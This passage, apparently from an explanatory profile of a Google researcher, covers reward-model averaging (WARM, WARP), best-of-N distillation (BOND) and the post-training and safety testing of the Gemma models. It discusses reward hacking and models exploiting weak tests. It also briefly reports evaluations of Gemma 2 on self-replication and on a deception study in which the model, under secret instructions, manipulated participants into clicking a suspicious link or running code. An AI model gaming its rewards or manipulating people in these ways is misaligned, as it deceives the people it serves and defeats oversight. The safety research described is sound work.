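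Later research has returned to these weaknesses. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which cites WARM, argues that correcting one bias redirects the optimisation pressure. For instance, a policy that no longer gains from length might turn to bullet points. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) addresses the mismatch between the reward model's data and the changing policy, and *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) seeks robustness through a causal analysis of the reward. No outside replication of the 79.4% result has turned up.

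Credit for WARM is clearer than for most of these papers. According to the slides, Ramé did the work as a student researcher, drawing on his doctoral research, with supervision from Ferret and Nino Vieillard and help from the rest of the team. He had already published a related paper without Dadashi, *Rewarded soups* (Ramé, Couairon and colleagues, 2023), which interpolated between the weights of models trained on different rewards. Dadashi is fourth of WARM's seven authors, so he appears to have been one of the team members who helped.

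He is again the fourth author, of ten, on WARP, which applies averaging to the policy. During RL, the KL penalty pulls the policy towards a running average of its own recent parameters instead of a fixed starting point, so the constraint loosens gradually. Next, the team merges several separately trained policies along an arc that preserves the size of their changes, which a straight average would shrink. Finally, it moves the merged model part of the way back to the start, which lowers the KL divergence proportionally more than the reward. The result can be the starting point for another round. In side-by-side comparisons with Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, the 7-billion-parameter Gemma scored 0.13 after one round, 0.18 after three and 0.17 after five. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the third-round model solved 66.8%, against 55.6% for the Gemma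 1.1 release. Each round requires several full RL runs, and the gains had stopped by the fourth. Research on weight arithmetic has continued with *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which cites both WARM and WARP and uses extrapolation between weights to steer models that write code.

### BOND: learning to imitate best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model without any RL. It draws $N$ responses from the language model and keeps the one with the highest reward score. This improves quality with only a small change in the policy, and both effects are easy to calculate.

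Take $N = 4$ and assume that no two responses tie. Compare the winner of the four with a fifth, fresh draw. All five come from the same distribution, so each has the same chance of being the best, and the fresh draw is best one time in five. The best of four therefore beats it 80% of the time; in general the figure is $N/(N+1)$. The change in the policy, measured by KL divergence from the original model, is at most

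$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N} = \log 4 - \frac{3}{4} \approx 0.64 .$$

Even $N = 1000$ gives only about 5.9, whereas RL runs in the WARM experiments drifted by hundreds. But the 80% win rate is based on the reward model's scores, so it applies to human readers only as far as the reward model is accurate. The method also has to generate four responses for each one the user receives.

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, set out to remove that cost by distillation: they trained the policy to produce, in a single draw, what best-of-N would have selected. For this they needed an exact formula for the target. Let $p(y)$ be the share of the original model's responses that score no higher than $y$. Without ties, and when any single response is very unlikely, best-of-N produces $y$ with probability

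$$\pi_{\text{BoN}}(y) = N\,p(y)^{N-1}\,\pi_0(y).$$

Best-of-N works mostly by avoiding bad answers. With $N = 4$, a response better than 90% of the others becomes 2.9 times as likely as before, a median response becomes half as likely, and a response better than only 10% of the others becomes 0.004 times as likely.

The best-of-N formula is also the solution to the usual RLHF problem with $\log p(y)$ as the reward and a KL weight of $1/(N-1)$, so choosing $N$ sets the strength of the penalty. This reward depends only on rank, so a response with an absurdly high score from the reward model counts as no more than the best of the batch. Sessa and colleagues conjectured that this makes reward hacking harder. That is a reasonable guess, but a bad answer that the reward model ranks first still gets the highest reward.

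#### The Jeffreys divergence and the moving anchor

To match the policy $\pi$ to the target, the team had to choose a measure of the difference, and KL divergence gives different results in its two directions. The forward direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{BoN}} \,\|\, \pi)$, amounts to drawing $N$ responses, keeping the best and training the policy to imitate it. The policy then tries to cover everything best-of-N might produce, and can spread itself too thin. The backward direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{BoN}})$, amounts to RL with the rank-based reward. It concentrates the policy on responses that are likely under the target, and can cost it its variety. BOND minimises a weighted mixture, the Jeffreys divergence:

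$$(1-\beta)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{BoN}} \,\|\, \pi) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{BoN}}).$$

Here $\beta$ is a mixing weight and no longer the strength of a penalty. The first tests used news summaries and an entailment reward like that of Roit and colleagues, with $N = 8$. An even mixture, $\beta = 0.5$, lowered both divergences. It raised the rank of the policy's responses about as much as the backward divergence alone did, and much more than the forward divergence alone did.

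Training with a large $N$ takes a lot of computation, since the forward part needs $N$ draws for every example. BOND avoids this by applying best-of-two repeatedly. The best of two draws from a best-of-two policy is the best of four draws from the original, and ten such rounds correspond to best-of-1,024. The algorithm trains the policy to imitate the best of two draws from an anchor, a copy of the policy that lags behind it and is updated as the policy improves.

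J-BOND, the practical version, needs only three responses per prompt, one from the policy and two from the anchor. The policy learns to imitate the better of the anchor's two responses. Its own response gets a reward of $-\log 16$ if it scores below both, and 0 otherwise. The value $-\log 16$ is chosen to match the ideal reward, $\log p(y)$, for a response of median quality. Such a response scores below both anchor responses a quarter of the time, so its expected reward is $-\tfrac14\log 16 = \log\tfrac12$. The anchor is a running average of the policy's parameters, as in WARP. On the 7-billion-parameter Gemma, this averaged anchor reached the same reward as one reset to the current policy every 50 steps, at a much lower KL divergence.

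The team then compared J-BOND with REINFORCE, a standard RL algorithm, on the same model at four penalty weights from 0.001 to 1. J-BOND obtained more reward at a given KL divergence than REINFORCE did at any of the four. The team also didn't have to choose a penalty weight for J-BOND, since its reward kept rising while the policy moved away from the start at a steady rate. But Sessa and colleagues noted that too large an $N$ leads to over-optimisation, and every move of the anchor raises the effective $N$, so somebody still has to decide when to stop. The curves don't show when that should be, because they plot the same reward on which the policy was training. WARM's control model was a stricter test. Google nevertheless used J-BOND for Gemma 1.1.

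*Faster WIND*, a later paper by another group, presents a method for speeding up iterative best-of-N distillation. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), which cites both papers, studies what a reward model can learn when the training data record the best of several responses.

Dadashi is second of BOND's twenty authors, after Pier Giuseppe Sessa. This is his most prominent position on any of the four papers. It suggests that he contributed substantially, but doesn't show whether his contribution was to the theory, the experiments or the direction of the project.

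## Reports on the released models: Bard, Gemma and Gemini Nano

On the homepage, Dadashi claims to have had a leading part in building "the RLHF layer" of the first Bard, and to have led the post-training of Gemma 1, 2, 3 and 3n and of Gemini Nano v3, which runs on the Pixel 10 phone. Google's technical reports on Gemma name the contributors, so outsiders can check part of this account. The claims about Bard and Gemini Nano have no known second source.

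### What the contributor lists confirm

*Gemma* (Gemma Team, 2024), the report on the first version, lists Dadashi third of twelve core contributors, in an order that is not alphabetical. Alek Andreev and Kathleen Kenealy are the technical leads. Dadashi joins them as a technical lead in *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, 2024), and is one of four technical leads in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2025), with Andreev, Cassidy Hardin and Hussenot. Armand Joulin is the overall lead for both Gemma 2 and Gemma 3.

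The lists don't show which part of the work each technical lead ran. They confirm that Dadashi had a senior role in Gemma 2 and 3, but only his homepage identifies it as post-training. That is very probably correct, since the Gemma 3 recipe uses three methods from papers he co-wrote. For the first Gemma, the report is evidence only of a substantial contribution. No contributor list has turned up for Gemma 3n, a version for phones.

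The phrase "RLHF layer" has no fixed meaning and could refer to Bard's reward model, the training software or the whole last stage of training. Hussenot, a close colleague, reports contributing to the post-training of numerous versions of Bard and Gemini, but his homepage does not mention Dadashi. Without a published recipe for the first Bard or for Nano v3, there is no way to judge how much Dadashi's work contributed to either model.

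### Gemma 1: supervised examples and an unnamed algorithm

The first Gemma came in two sizes, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. Its post-training began with supervised fine-tuning on English prompts and answers, some written by people and some generated by other models. To choose the mixture of examples, the team gave the same unseen prompts to a test model and a baseline, shuffled the answers, and used a larger model to pick the better one.

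The next step was RLHF. Human raters compared answers, and the team fitted a reward model to their choices with the usual logistic formula. The team then trained the policy with "a novel reinforcement learning algorithm" that the *Gemma* report neither names nor describes. A large model again compared the results with a baseline, partly to catch reward hacking, much as the control model did in the WARM experiments. For the Gemma 1.1 update, the team used the J-BOND algorithm.

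Google had raters compare both sizes of Gemma 1.1 with Mistral 7B v0.2 Instruct, an open model about as large as the bigger Gemma. With ties counted as half a win, the 7-billion-parameter Gemma won 61.2% of the time on about 1,000 instruction-following prompts and 63.5% on about 400 safety prompts. The smaller Gemma won 45% and 60.1% of the time, so raters found it safer than Mistral's model but worse at following instructions.

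### Gemma 2: a teacher, a larger reward model and averaging

For Gemma 2, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, a larger model became the teacher and wrote most of the answers in the supervised examples. The team also used distillation, in which the student learns the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. If $P_T(x\mid c)$ is the probability that the teacher gives to token $x$ after the text $c$, and $P_S(x\mid c)$ is the student's, the student minimises

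$$-\sum_x P_T(x\mid c)\,\log P_S(x\mid c).$$

If the text so far is "The cook made" and the teacher gives "soup" 60% and "stew" 30%, the student learns both numbers. Ordinary training would show it only the word that one author wrote. The team used this formula to pre-train the two smaller models. In post-training, it applied the same idea to the student's own answers.

That choice counters the drift seen in Dadashi's imitation research, because the student also learns how to continue after its own mistakes. The method comes partly from the same circle of researchers. The *Gemma 2* report cites a paper by Rishabh Agarwal, Vieillard, Geist, Bachem and others, which Dadashi did not co-write.

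The RL algorithm was similar to Gemma 1.1's, but the reward model was new. It was about ten times as large as the policy and better suited to long conversations. Finally, the team averaged models from several runs with different settings, citing WARP.

The results were good for mid-2024. Raters held conversations with the models in 500 scenarios and scored their satisfaction from 1 to 5. The average was 3.32 for the 7-billion-parameter Gemma 1.1, 3.64 for the smallest Gemma 2 and 4.20 for the largest. The largest Gemma 2 followed every instruction on 37.7% of prompts, up from 24.3% for Gemma 1.1.

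Google also reported ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between the answers of two unnamed models. The votes produce an Elo rating. On the usual scale, a lead of $d$ points means an expected win rate of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}.$$

Gemma 2 27B scored 1218 points and Llama 3 70B, a much larger open model from Meta, scored 1206, which implies that Gemma would win about 52% of the votes between them. Gemma also scored slightly above the January 2024 version of Bard, which had 1208. Gemma's score calls for caution because some of its training prompts may have resembled those on which people voted. The Gemma team had trained on prompts, though not answers, from LMSYS-chat-1M, a collection of real conversations published by LMSYS, which also ran the Arena.

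### Gemma 3: rewards from checked answers

Gemma 3 is the clearest link between Dadashi's research and a released model. The team distilled it from a large, already post-trained teacher model, then ran RL with what it called improved versions of BOND, WARM and WARP, but has not described the improvements.

The rewards also became more varied. Averaged reward models, trained on human feedback, scored qualities that require human judgment. Rewards for mathematics came from comparing the model's answer with the known solution, and rewards for programming came from running the code. A model can't raise these last two rewards by flattering the user or writing longer answers, but it can still exploit a poorly written test. Such rewards also work only for tasks with answers that a program can check.

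The team wrote that these changes made Gemma 3 4B "competitive with Gemma2-27B-IT" and Gemma 3 27B comparable to Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of Google's larger closed models. The main results from March 2025 only partly support these claims.

| Benchmark | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 56.9 | 43.6 | 67.5 | 75.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 20.4 | 12.6 | 29.7 | 34.2 |
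| Bird-SQL (database queries) | 46.7 | 36.3 | 54.4 | 54.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 34.3 | 30.8 | 42.4 | 59.1 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 9.2 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 24.9 |
| FACTS Grounding (keeping to a source text) | 62.4 | 70.1 | 74.9 | 80.0 |
| Global MMLU-Lite (knowledge in many languages) | 68.6 | 54.5 | 75.1 | 80.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 55.6 | 75.6 | 89.0 | 86.5 |
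| HiddenMath (unpublished problems) | 14.8 | 43.0 | 60.3 | 52.0 |

The 4-billion-parameter model outscored its much larger predecessor on three of the nine tests, two of them in mathematics. It was well behind on knowledge, as expected, because a smaller model can store fewer facts. This was still a considerable achievement for a model that fits on a phone or laptop, but "competitive" describes its mathematics much better than its general ability. Gemma 3 27B outscored Gemini 1.5 Pro only in mathematics and tied with it on database queries.

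Arena voters were more favourable, giving Gemma 3 27B a preliminary rating of 1338, which tied for ninth place. It ranked above the far larger DeepSeek-V3 (1318) and below DeepSeek-R1 (1363). Gemma 2 27B was rated 1220 on the same list, and Gemma 3's 118-point lead over it corresponds to winning about two votes in three.

### Why the effect of one step is hard to isolate

The math scores are the best evidence that the gains came from post-training as well as from a better base model. On MATH, the 27-billion-parameter base models scored 42.1 for Gemma 2 and 50.0 for Gemma 3, a gap of about 8 points. After post-training, the gap was 33 points. The comparison is rough because the base models were given four worked examples and the post-trained models were given none, but a difference that large is hard to explain by the test format.

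The new mathematical rewards may not have been responsible, since Gemma 3 also had a different teacher, different data and a revised RL algorithm, any of which could have helped. To separate their effects, the team would have to repeat post-training with one component removed, which is called an ablation. Removing each of five components in turn takes five extra runs, and more if the components depend on one another. For example, RL may add little if the teacher is strong. The settings that suit the full recipe may also be wrong for the reduced one. A company preparing a release has little reason to use its computing power this way.

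The Gemma team ran ablations on other parts of the models. In the *Gemma 2* report, a small model pre-trained with distillation averaged 67.7 on three benchmarks, compared with 60.3 without it. The reports give no such figures for the reward model, the RL algorithm or the averaging. The first report states that supervised fine-tuning and RLHF were both important, but gives no numbers. The WARM, WARP and BOND papers contain controlled comparisons, but on earlier models and with earlier versions of the methods.

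Even the combined effect of post-training was not always positive. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* claims "gains across all capabilities", but its long-context results include some large losses, which it does not explain. On RULER, which tests whether a model can use information spread through a very long text, the 12-billion-parameter model's score at a length of 128,000 tokens fell from 80.7 before post-training to 57.1 after it, and the 27-billion-parameter model's score fell from 72.9 to 66.0.

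A later Gemma variant is another reason not to attribute the models' performance entirely to the recipe. *T5Gemma 2* (2025) describes models with a separate encoder for reading the input, which outperformed Gemma 3 on most capabilities after only light post-training. At the 4-billion-parameter size, T5Gemma 2 averaged 63.1 for science, mathematics and code, against 60.9 for Gemma 3. The extra encoder makes the comparison unequal, and scores also vary with test conditions. Gemma 3 4B scores 84.0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in this comparison and 89.2 in its own report.

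Outside researchers can't fill the gap because Google published only the base and finished versions of Gemma 3. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes language models, compared those two versions. It could follow the changes in OLMo and Apertus step by step because their developers also published checkpoints after each stage. Google's reports also omit the teacher's identity, the amount of preference data, the number of reward models averaged and how the different rewards were combined, so an outside team could build something similar to the Gemma 3 recipe but couldn't reproduce it.

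### Safety measures and tests

The Gemma team filtered harmful and personal material out of the training data. It then used supervised fine-tuning and RLHF to steer the models away from content Google's policies forbid, such as hate speech or instructions for self-harm. To reduce invented facts, it also added examples of hedging, refusing and attributing claims to a source text. All the Gemma reports state in almost the same words that this improved factuality without harming other abilities, but none gives figures.

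The first report acknowledges the limits of such training. Once a model has been downloaded, Google can't filter its outputs as it can on its own servers, or stop somebody from fine-tuning the weights for malicious purposes. The team still expected the release to have a negligible effect on overall risk, since more capable systems were already available.

Gemma 2 had the most detailed published tests. Human raters scored its three sizes between 55% and 57.8% against GPT-4o on a set of safety prompts, compared with 42.8% for the 7-billion-parameter Gemma 1.1. But average toxicity on the automated RealToxicity benchmark rose slightly, from 8.04 for Gemma 1.1 to 8.84 for Gemma 2 27B.

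The team also looked for dangerous capabilities in Gemma 2 27B. It solved 34 of 76 simple hacking challenges but only 1 of 26 harder ones. On the simple challenges, an earlier Gemma model specialised in code solved 12 and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 62. Gemma 2 27B failed all ten tasks related to copying itself to other machines and acquiring resources. In a study of deception, the model had secret instructions to manipulate participants, who believed they were talking to a chatbot that would help them learn. It persuaded 34% to click a suspicious link and 11% to run obscure code. The Gemini models had similar success. Google noted that people probably trust what they meet in a research study.

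For Gemma 3, the team cut its testing back to policy violations and knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. It argued that thorough tests of a more capable model often give enough assurance about a weaker one. That is reasonable for raw ability, but less so for an open model, because users can retrain it, while Google keeps control of a model on its own servers. The reports describe no test in which evaluators fine-tuned Gemma to remove its refusals. They also became less informative. For Gemma 3, the team described the violation rate as "significantly low overall", without giving a number, and hazard knowledge only as low.

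### Gemma 4 and the leadership of the team in late 2026

Sanseviero and Schmid (2025) counted over 100 million Gemma downloads in March 2025 in *Introducing Gemma 3*, and Farabet and Lacombe (2026) announced one billion in August 2026 in *Inside the Gemmaverse*. The current generation is Gemma 4, and Lacombe and Martins (2026) presented its 12-billion-parameter version in June in *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*. Razzaq (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response* that Google DeepMind had used Gemma 4 to build CellGemma, a model of how cells respond to drugs, released in December. Mohta and Golden (2026) announced a new version of the medical model on December 3 in *Introducing MedGemma 2*.

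The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) covers post-training in less than a page. The approach is "similar" to that of Gemma 3, with one significant addition, a thinking mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The report doesn't name an RL algorithm or reward, and it doesn't cite BOND, WARM or WARP, though they may well still be in use.

Gemma 4 31B scored 89.2 on the 2026 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 20.8 for Gemma 3 27B. Google gave no AIME score for Gemma 4 with thinking switched off, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the new mode. Without thinking, Gemma 4 31B scored 96.4 on RULER, a test of long texts, at 128,000 tokens, compared with 66.0 for Gemma 3 27B. On the Arena list of June 19, 2026, Gemma 4 31B ranked 43rd with 1451 points, the highest score among open models that use all their parameters for every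 token. The top closed model, Claude Fable 5, had 1508. Gemma 3 27B, which had been in the top ten 15 months earlier, ranked 157th.

In the safety section, Google claims major improvements over earlier Gemma models in every category of content, with few unjustified refusals, but again gives no figures. Google ran these tests without external filters, which is appropriate for a model that people download. But the report contains no results on hacking, hazardous knowledge or persuasion, although Google published such results for a Gemma 2 model that is far less capable than Gemma 4.

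Dadashi and Hussenot are both core contributors to Gemma 4, but the contributor list is alphabetical and doesn't identify leads. A copy of Dadashi's homepage from March 2026 describes Dadashi as leading the post-training of Gemma models, while a copy of Hussenot's from June 2026 reads "I lead the Gemma post-training team". They may share the job, as they shared the title of technical lead on Gemma 3. Hussenot may also have taken over, since the latest model on Dadashi's page is Gemma 3n and the page could be out of date. Hussenot appears to have been a leader of the team in mid-2026, but there is no known later source showing whether Dadashi still leads it too.
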